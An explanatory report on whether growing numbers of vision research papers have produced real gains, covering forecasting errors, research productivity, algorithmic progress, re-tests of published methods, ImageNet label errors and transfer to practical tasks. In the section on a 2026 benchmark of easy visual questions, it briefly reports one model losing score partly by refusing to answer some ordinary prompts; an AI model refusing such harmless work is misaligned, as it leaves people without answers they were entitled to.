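Mühlbacher also defended the forecasters' accuracy. Prieto had reported that about 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over all the possible answers, which he described as narrowly beating chance. Mühlbacher pointed out that even a perfect forecast can fail this test fairly often. For example, a perfect forecast for the total of two fair dice gives each total its true probability, while an even spread gives each of the 11 totals 1 in 11. The perfect forecast does better only when the total is from 5 to 9, which happens two times in three. By that standard, 70% isn't a poor result, though a perfect forecaster's percentage would vary by question.

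He also objected to Prieto's comparison of these forecasts with others on Metaculus. Prieto had scored each forecast as it stood when the question closed, which for many AI questions was more than a year before the answer was known. Most Metaculus questions close much nearer to the event, when forecasters know more. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. Metaculus later opened a question on whether its forecasters would keep underestimating progress on AI benchmarks.

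### What a forecasting error measures

In 2021 and 2022, vision researchers posted more papers each year, and the best ImageNet score allowed under the tournament's rules rose from 86.8% in June 2021 to 88.3% in January 2022. Forecasters overestimated the growth in papers and underestimated the rise in scores, so their errors had opposite signs even though both measures rose. If they had correctly predicted slower growth in papers, the first error would have disappeared without any change in the papers, the scores or any connection between them.

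The tournament results are therefore not evidence that paper counts and capability have diverged or that they move together. Testing this would require comparing the two sets of results, for instance by checking whether subjects with faster growth in papers later made faster progress, and neither tournament was designed to do that.

Biases can also change direction from one group of forecasters to the next. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, found weak evidence that forecasters on the site had expected more AI progress than occurred. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to overtake human workers within about 15 years. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined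 annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue was the survey's largest underestimate, whereas in Prieto's data economic measures had tended to fall short of expectations and benchmarks had exceeded them.

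## Has more research produced more capability?

Vision models have improved as the number of papers has grown, but for robust accuracy the improvement per paper has fallen sharply. More computing power and data account for much of the progress in vision, and a few methods account for much of the rest. Many other published improvements shrank or vanished when researchers tuned the old and new methods equally well.

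### Progress per researcher

Economists use the term research productivity for progress divided by research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found it falling everywhere they looked, including in computer chips, crops and medicine. Their 2017 working paper defines it as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. Keeping up that rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was.

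This result depends on treating each doubling as the same amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, calls that choice odd. By its count, chips have gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next one will add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. If progress is measured in transistors added, each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

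Progress can continue even when research productivity falls. Chip density kept growing because companies hired more researchers, and *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same paper, argues that stagnation doesn't necessarily follow when ideas get harder to find.

The choice of unit is even more awkward for accuracy, which can't keep doubling because it can't pass 100%.

### Papers per point of robust accuracy

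Nobody has counted the researchers working on adversarial examples, but there are rough counts of papers. In a reading list last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) mentions more than 1,000. Later totals were more than 3,000 in 2021 or later and 13,697 in September 2025. Waseda University found another 2,806 over the following year.

The table compares these counts with the CIFAR-10 record, assuming the figure of 3,000 dates from late 2021. The last column shows how many papers it took to halve the gap between the record and 90%, roughly the accuracy people reached on attacked images. This unit is closer to the one Bloom and colleagues used.

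| Period | Papers a year | Points gained a year | Papers per point | Papers per halving of the gap to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 to November 2019 | 420 | 6.5 | 65 | 1,700 |
| November 2019 to late 2021 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 280 | 5,300 |
| Late 2021 to September 2025 | 2,700 | 1.8 | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,900 | 0 | no gain | no gain |

The figures for 2017 to 2019 are approximate because they include every earlier paper on the subject. Counting Wu and colleagues' unlisted result of 74.97% would lower the 1,500 figure to about 1,300.

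Between 2017–2019 and 2021–2025, papers per point rose 23-fold and papers per halving rose 12-fold. Points are harder to gain near a ceiling, and the choice of unit changes the result here by about a factor of two. Even a 12-fold rise would be a large fall in productivity if all these papers had been trying to raise the record.

Of the 40 papers from August 2026 that scored highest on Waseda University's classifier, only about six, judging by their titles, are about making ordinary image classifiers more robust. That share was presumably higher in 2018, before attacks on language models became a separate subject, so some of the apparent fall in productivity comes from a change of topic.

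Attack papers complicate the ratio further. One that exposes a false record lowers the best known robust accuracy, so it would count as negative progress, even though it may save other researchers years of building on a defence that doesn't work.

Counting only the models that developers entered on the leaderboard gives a very different answer. *VanillaBench* lists 98, or about three for each point gained since 2017. But this count leaves out failed attempts that nobody submitted and the work on attacks, data and network design that the entries relied on.

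Productivity on this benchmark has still almost certainly fallen. The record closed the gap to 90% only about half as fast in 2021–2025 as in 2017–2019, so even if the number of papers aimed at the record never grew, each later paper would have achieved about half as much. The later record models also used far more computing power, which a paper count does not measure.

### Methods, computing power and data

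A rising score doesn't show how much researchers' new methods contributed, because developers also train on more images with more computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate these causes for ImageNet. They collected published models and recorded each one's accuracy, year, number of training images and estimated training compute, then fitted the formula

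accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. C is effective compute, which rises with the year and with the logarithm of the compute used. D is effective data, which rises in the same way with the year and the number of images. If compute and the number of images stay the same, the formula attributes any improvement in later years to better methods.

In the central estimates, each year raises C by 0.159 and each doubling of compute raises it by 0.107. A year of better methods therefore raises C about as much as one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of about four to 25 months.

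That interval is extremely wide. Halving the compute requirement every 25 months would reduce it about 26-fold over ten years, while halving it every three and a half months, the unrounded lower limit, would reduce it about 15 billion-fold.

Splitting a gain in accuracy between causes is hard because the causes interact. Suppose a new method alone adds 4 points, extra compute alone adds 6, and both together add 14. The method gets credit for 4 points if it is counted first but 8 if it is counted second. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average each cause's credit over every possible order. In this example, the method would get 6 points and compute 8.

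| Models compared | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

In the pairs Erdil and Besiroglu compared, methods accounted for between 25% and 70% of the improvement, with larger shares in the early years. They conclude that methods and compute were about equally important overall.

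This estimate is rough because the dataset was small and very different settings of the formula fitted it almost equally well. The researchers also assumed that methods improve at a constant rate. They measured data only by the number of images, so any gains from better-chosen images would be attributed to better methods.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for reaching 60% accuracy and less than one month for reaching 88%. The second figure is so short because early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%.

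Better methods have also improved performance. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Its error rate fell by more than half with no extra data or compute.

### How few methods make the difference?

Perhaps only a few methods are useful. Earlier researchers had estimated that a language model needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this improvement by removing the improvements in a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed.

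Most of the improvements saved little, often less than a third of the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so the full set gave a 7.9-fold saving over an older type of network, compared with the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying the separate gains. If each improvement had come from a different paper that reported its gain correctly, combining the reported gains would still have overstated progress by almost a factor of three.

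Two changes had effects that grew with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which relate all the pieces of a passage to each other. The other was a correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. By extending their trends to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold improvement:

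352 (Transformers) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else)

Gains of this kind multiply, so they compared logarithms, and by that measure the two changes account for 88% of the total.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger models that all use the same improvement to the Transformer. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The developers in this example discover nothing after the initial improvement, so all the apparent growth comes from spending more on compute.

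The 88% figure is uncertain because none of the Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had more than 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that extrapolating from such small models spans about five orders of magnitude, and that estimates of yearly efficiency gains, including their error margins, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Even estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three with halving times of six to eight months and argues that two measure the efficiency of training a model and the third measures the efficiency of running it.

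Better data may matter more than any of these methods. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small language models on every combination of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and relied on other research for their estimate that it contributed about threefold at most.

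These are all results for language models, and vision could differ, but there are signs of a similar pattern. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer at the scale of the 1989 network, and it did badly, although large vision transformers are among the best models on ImageNet. In 2020, extra images improved robust accuracy more than a larger network did. Eight papers, about one in 1,700 of those on Carlini's list, are enough to trace the record for robust accuracy since 2017. But the recent teams among the eight depended on image generators that other researchers had invented for a different purpose.

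### What happened when everyone got the same tuning

A new method can beat an old one only because its developers spent more time adjusting it. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested this in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and is used in image search and face verification. For four years, metric learning papers had claimed large gains, often more than double the accuracy of methods from around 2006.

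Musgrave and colleagues found that many of these comparisons were unfair. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its rivals, and that network was already better before any metric learning. Another team's code included an adjustment, not mentioned in their paper, that was worth two points. In most papers, researchers also had no separate validation set, so they used the test set to decide when to stop training or which settings to use.

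The old methods' scores were artificially low as well. A 2016 implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and a poor setting for one of the methods. Other researchers kept copying its results into their papers instead of rerunning the old methods.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods with the same network and image processing. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, chose the best without looking at the test set, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table shows how often a test image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

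| Test images | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Metric learning clearly works, but 13 years of new methods improved results by at most about four points, and not at all on bird images. Testing under equal conditions can still favour some methods. For example, when Musgrave and colleagues processed more images at a time, one of the weaker methods did about as well as the rest on bird images.

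In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. The researchers gave seven versions the same basic design and tried up to 100 combinations of settings for each. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and a worse version could beat a better one if it was tuned more. No version consistently beat one from the original GAN paper.

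However, the GANs described as similar differed widely on some datasets. On celebrity faces, a version called WGAN-GP had an FID of 30, compared with 55 for the original (lower is better). On handwritten digits it did much worse, with 20 against 7. The choice of GAN therefore mattered for a given task, but a paper that reported only the dataset where its method did best would have given a false picture of general progress.

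Gonçalves and colleagues' 2026 re-test of seven robustness add-ons also gave mixed results. These re-tests show that researchers can publish papers with rising scores on a subject for years while its methods hardly improve. But each re-test covers one subject, and researchers are more likely to re-test a subject when they already suspect a problem, so the results don't show that most gains in vision are false.

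Image generation also shows that the wider field can advance anyway. The best GAN in Lucic and colleagues' test had an FID of about 55 on CIFAR-10. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues were using diffusion models with an FID of 1.65. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since even real photographs scored about 5 in the earlier one, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement. It came largely from a different kind of model rather than from variations on the GAN.

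### Papers and the recent acceleration

Progress in general AI capability has recently sped up, and so has publishing. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI examined four measures of progress: an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure and checked how well they predicted later results.

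Three of the four measures accelerated. The best fit used separate trend lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI also had little data from before reasoning models.

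The number of computer-science papers on arXiv also grew faster after 2022 than in the three years before. More research may have produced the acceleration in capability, but there are at least two other explanations. Investors enthusiastic about AI could have increased both by funding larger models and drawing more people into research. Better models also make papers easier to write, so some of the growth in publications is a result of greater capability.

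The acceleration is also weak evidence of progress in vision, because Epoch AI found it mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. During the same period, the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy didn't change.

The gain per paper would again depend on the unit. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every year while the number of papers published each year grows by 25%. The gain per paper then falls by 20% a year if measured in doublings, but rises by 60% a year if measured in extra hours of task length. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of task length, which treats every doubling as equal, as Bloom and colleagues do. That suits trend lines, but it may not be the measure that matters to someone who wants a task done.

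### The case for publishing so much

Publishing many papers can be worthwhile even if few of them contain decisive ideas. Suppose one paper in 1,000 contains such an idea and nobody can tell in advance which one. A field would then need about 2,300 papers to have a 90% chance of producing at least one. If that idea were as valuable as the Transformer, the effort spent on the other papers would be easy to justify.

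Measures of efficiency also miss some of what research achieves. Patel and Han argue that many new methods mainly helped by letting developers train larger models without the training breaking down or running out of memory. A method like this may save almost no compute on a small model, so it would show little benefit in their own experiment.

*What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) describes progress in vision as "more than just myriad arXiv papers with monotonically improving bold numbers". It cites everyday uses such as face detection on phones and attributes recent progress in object recognition partly to the ImageNet dataset and its competition. Both gave thousands of researchers something to work on and a way to compare results, though neither was a new method.

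Open publication also lets researchers correct each other. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a formula that led developers to use too little training text. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better one, the Chinchilla result, in 2022, and others then traced the mistake to causes such as the small size of the models in the original tests. Outsiders could not have found the error if the 2020 formula had stayed inside one company. Publication also helps train students, who learn by repeating and extending other people's work, though this benefit is hard to measure.

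These are strong arguments for doing a lot of research in public, but they justify the re-tested papers less well. A failed attempt helps others only if they can see that it failed. Most of the ICLR 2018 defences that Carlini discusses in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* had done nothing to improve robustness, and the metric-learning papers reported steady gains over baselines that nobody had run properly. Anyone choosing a method to build on had to trust those claims or repeat the experiments, which can take a lot of computing time. Lucic and colleagues' comparison would have taken almost seven years on a single graphics chip.

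## Do better vision scores hold on new images and new tasks?

Classifiers that score higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have also done better on new photographs of the same kind, although they make more mistakes on those than on the original test images. Benchmark scores are much more weakly linked to performance on images that don't come from the web, such as retinal scans and satellite pictures. The best general models of 2026 answer nearly all of the simple visual questions in one recent test, but they are still least reliable at vision.

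### Rebuilding the test sets

Researchers have tested so many models on the same images that they may have selected models that happen to suit those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the source of the original dataset, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students took the role of the original labellers. For ImageNet, the researchers used photos uploaded to Flickr around the time of the original collection. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 candidate images for a class and selected those that showed it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers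 then chose 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images within each class.

Every model tested scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
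| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet, an early deep network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. That leaves over-fitting to the old test images, or some difference between the old images and the new ones. Over-fitting should be worst in the newest models, which came after the most rounds of tuning. Their scores on the new images would level off while their scores on the old ones kept rising. Instead, the models lay close to a straight line on each dataset:

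CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original ImageNet test therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues took this to mean that more accurate models are also more robust, but a uniform increase in difficulty can produce the same slope. In a simple model they propose, the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every image has a difficulty of 0, networks with skills of 1 and 0.2 score 84.1% and 57.9%. If the difficulty rises to 0.4, they score 72.6% and 42.1%. The gap grows from 26.2 points to 30.5, a slope of 1.16, although the images became harder by the same amount for both networks. These made-up scores are close to the real ones for PNASNet and AlexNet.

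The newest models don't fall below the line, which is the better evidence against over-fitting. Tuning could still have inflated every model's original score by a similar amount, which this test would not detect. Recht and colleagues suggest that over-fitting may not be severe because researchers use test sets in limited ways or because the networks they try are too similar to one another.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist small crafted changes fell almost exactly on the line, so adversarial training gave it no extra protection on the new images.

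### Were the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test. On the version made from the images that workers had selected most often, with an average selection frequency of 93%, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the other easier version, with an average of 85%, they scored 3.2 points lower than on the original, and on the matched set, with an average of 73%, they scored 11.8 points lower. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks developed after AlexNet.

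Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that even the matched set was harder than its makers intended, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Candidate pictures from Flickr were on average less recognisable than ImageNet's, so a Flickr picture with a high selection frequency was more likely to have got it by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency. Similarly, if someone flips 10,000 fair coins ten times each, about ten of them will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

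When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. Adjusting for the new measurements cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and a statistical model of the remaining noise cut it further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The slope fell to about 1.01.

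This correction shrinks the drop a lot, but the case against over-fitting still mostly holds, because a slope of one means that gains on the old images carried over in full. The correction also doesn't rule out weaknesses in the models, since Recht and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the old ones.

### Robustness beyond accuracy

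A more accurate model usually does better on every test, so a high score on unusual images doesn't show that a model is especially robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. β(acc₁) is the shifted-test accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

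The ImageNet line above can stand in for β, although Taori and colleagues fitted theirs on a different scale. An ordinary model that scores 80% on the original test should score about 68.6% on the new one. Suppose its developers retrain it with a new technique, and it then scores 76% on the original test and 66% on the new one. The line predicts 64.2% for a model at 76%, so the retrained model has an effective robustness of 1.8 points. But its accuracy on the new images has fallen by 2.6 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and a useful technique has to improve both measures.

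"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, which are sets of unaltered images that differ from the standard test. Most techniques for making models robust did not help with the natural shifts. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. On ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test, it had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to PGD attacks and 0.24 with resistance to artificial damage such as blur or noise. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points when the shift was between neighbouring frames of a video. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that standard models still did better on the hardest frames.

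Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. In one of the best results on ImageNetV2, the accuracy of a network trained with 300 million extra images fell 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images gained nothing. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change, which suggests that adding more images of the same kind isn't enough.

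CLIP, which learned from captioned images from the web, later made much larger gains. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced the improvement to where the training images came from, and ruled out the number of images, the captions and the training loss as the main causes. A drawing or an oddly lit photograph may be new to a network trained on ImageNet but familiar to CLIP. In that case, some of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from having trained on images similar to those in the test.

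### From ImageNet to other tasks

Most developers who use an ImageNet network have a different task in mind, so they fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on images from that task. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, fine-tuned 16 networks on 12 datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96. It was 0.99 when they trained only a simple classifier on top of each unchanged network.

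The second result depended on retraining all the networks in the same way. With publicly released versions, the correlation was low. Some common training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but affected the new tasks as much as replacing the best network with the worst. ImageNet training also hardly helped on two datasets that require fine distinctions. It raised one network's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.3% on car models and from 88.8% to 89.0% on aircraft.

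All 12 datasets came from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead chose six that organisations or scientists had assembled for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned each one's settings extensively. Newer networks did better than the oldest ones on most tasks, but above about 70% ImageNet accuracy, performance on ImageNet and on the tasks was largely unrelated. The slope in the table is the gain on the task, on a 0–100 scale, for each additional point on ImageNet.

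| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Find proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify wild animals | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose plant disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellites | 0.00 | 0.05 |

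A network ten points better on ImageNet would, by these slopes, gain 2.9 points on proteins and 0.2 on cassava leaves.

EuroSAT is a poor test of transfer because nearly every network scored above 98.5%, leaving little room for improvement. The eye-disease task had more room, but the gains came from work on the task itself. The winners of a public contest on it scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. Using larger images, extra data and more varied altered copies of the training images, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from ResNet-50 and 0.890 from ResNet-152, even though ResNet-152 does better on ImageNet. The altered copies alone added about 0.03.

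The narrow range of ImageNet scores may have lowered the correlations in the table, but it can't be the only reason they are low. Kornblith and colleagues' networks covered an even narrower range, from 71.6% to 80.8%, and Fang and colleagues found a strong relation on CIFAR-10 using their own procedure.

Their explanation is that web test sets resemble web training sets almost by definition. A large enough network trained on enough web pictures will have learned from images similar to most of those in a web benchmark. Camera-trap images may not have such close matches, because the camera photographs whatever triggers it, often at an awkward angle and sometimes after the animal has left the frame. Retinal photographs come from specialised equipment, and grading them depends on signs of disease that are not needed to identify any ImageNet class. The six practical datasets are also further from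 ImageNet than the web datasets are by FID, a statistical measure of distance between sets of images.

Similarity to ImageNet doesn't fully explain which tasks benefit from higher ImageNet accuracy. The gains were largest on microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, and almost absent on cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks may help on tasks where performance still has much room to improve, as it did for proteins. Training on different data also helped in some cases, with a large CLIP model beating all the earlier networks on four of the six tasks.

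### When the answer key is wrong

Later gains on ImageNet are also less meaningful because many of its labels are wrong or incomplete. The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, and each image received a single label even if it showed a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected alternative labels from a varied set of models. They had five people judge the labels for each image on which the models and the original label did not all agree, 24,889 images in total. Under the new labels, any valid answer counts as correct.

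By this standard, the original labels were 90.0% accurate, and the two best models of the time scored slightly higher, at 90.5%. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 19.7 points on the original labels and 20.1 on the new ones. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, the best single model, it rose by 12.3 points on the original labels but only 7.6 on the new ones.

Some of the missing gain came from learning patterns in how the images were labelled. Most ImageNet pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognised everything in these pictures and chose among the valid labels at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, so it must have learned which valid label the procedure tended to record.

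But the later progress looks more substantial when measured by the percentage of errors removed. Noisy Student made 51% fewer errors than ResNet-50 on the old labels and 45% fewer on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues also had people examine the models' remaining errors and found that clear mistakes were steadily rarer in more accurate models.

These results need not contradict the near-perfect carry-over to ImageNetV2, because the two tests check different things. Recht and colleagues collected new images but repeated the old labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the quirks of that procedure would presumably score higher on both sets. Their test is good evidence against over-fitting to particular images, but not against over-fitting to the way people labelled them.

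Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using trained annotators and help from recent models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, a third of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a top network trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. But on single-class images where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gave a valid answer 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 only 35.6%, probably because EVA-02 had learned to repeat some of the old mistakes.

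Newer test sets built on ImageNet's classes have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabelled, as are 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs. If so, label errors explain part of the drop in accuracy on these sets. The estimate relies on images where two different models give the same answer and it differs from the label. It assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on the new images than on the old. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

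### Current models and easy questions

The relabelled images also allow up-to-date tests of distribution shift. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 single-class images as showing a toy, drawing or other imitation of the real object. EfficientNetV2, an ImageNet classifier, was 9.8 points less accurate on these than on single-class images in general, while three general models that handle both text and images were only 1.3 to 2.3 points less accurate.

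When the researchers cut each object out of its surroundings, the order of models also changed. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the cut-outs, while Google's Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7% and moved slightly ahead. This is a harsh test for ImageNet networks, because many of the cut-outs are small background objects they were never trained to name, but it shows that rankings aren't always as stable when the images change as they were on ImageNetV2.

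The strongest models of late 2026 do very well on easy questions when scored on a single try, but less well when they must answer several variants correctly over repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all, with tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly in four tries each, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

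Some of that fall occurs because one mistake in 16 attempts fails the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes were spread randomly, it would pass about 70% of families (0.978 to the power 16). It did much better because it failed on the same few prompts nearly every time. Weaker models made more scattered mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, fell from 91.2% on single attempts to 63.0% on whole families, partly because it refused to answer some prompts.

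One AI judge attributed about 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and a second attributed 72%. That share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. A comparison within one model is more informative. Longer reasoning raised the share of mathematical and algorithmic families that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised the share of visual families only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't help much when a model has misread the image, for example by miscounting mugs.

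People had the opposite pattern. On a larger set of candidate questions, they were most accurate on the visual ones and least accurate on the mathematical ones. But Kelly and colleagues don't show that people are more reliable overall. Individuals correctly answered 90.8% of the final questions they were given, a lower share than the best models, even though the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of four people missed. They also didn't test whether the same person would be right every time.

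Other new tests show larger gaps. *GestaltBench* (2026) has a 60-item version that requires combining local details into a whole. Three models, including GPT-5.5, scored 18% to 30% on it, and people scored 67%, although only two people took it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer.

Tests like these can exaggerate how far behind models are, because their makers often look for questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* included only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Weaknesses found this way can also disappear quickly. The makers of ImageNet-A used one network to choose its images. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than that one scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but among stronger networks each extra point on ImageNet came with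 at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

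## Have better vision models worked better in real use?

Some better vision models have also worked better in real use. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with a vision model found more breast cancers while doing a little over half the usual reading. Face recognition makes far fewer mistakes than it did ten years ago. But hundreds of papers on detecting COVID-19 in chest scans produced no model that reviewers considered fit for clinical use, and an accurate eye-disease model was hard to use in Thai clinics with poor lighting and slow internet.

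### What a test score leaves out

A typical test set contains many examples of what the model has to find. In real use they may be rare, in which case a much larger share of the model's alarms will be false. For example, a detector might flag 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of the people who are well (its specificity). If half the people in the test set are ill, 90% of its alarms are right.

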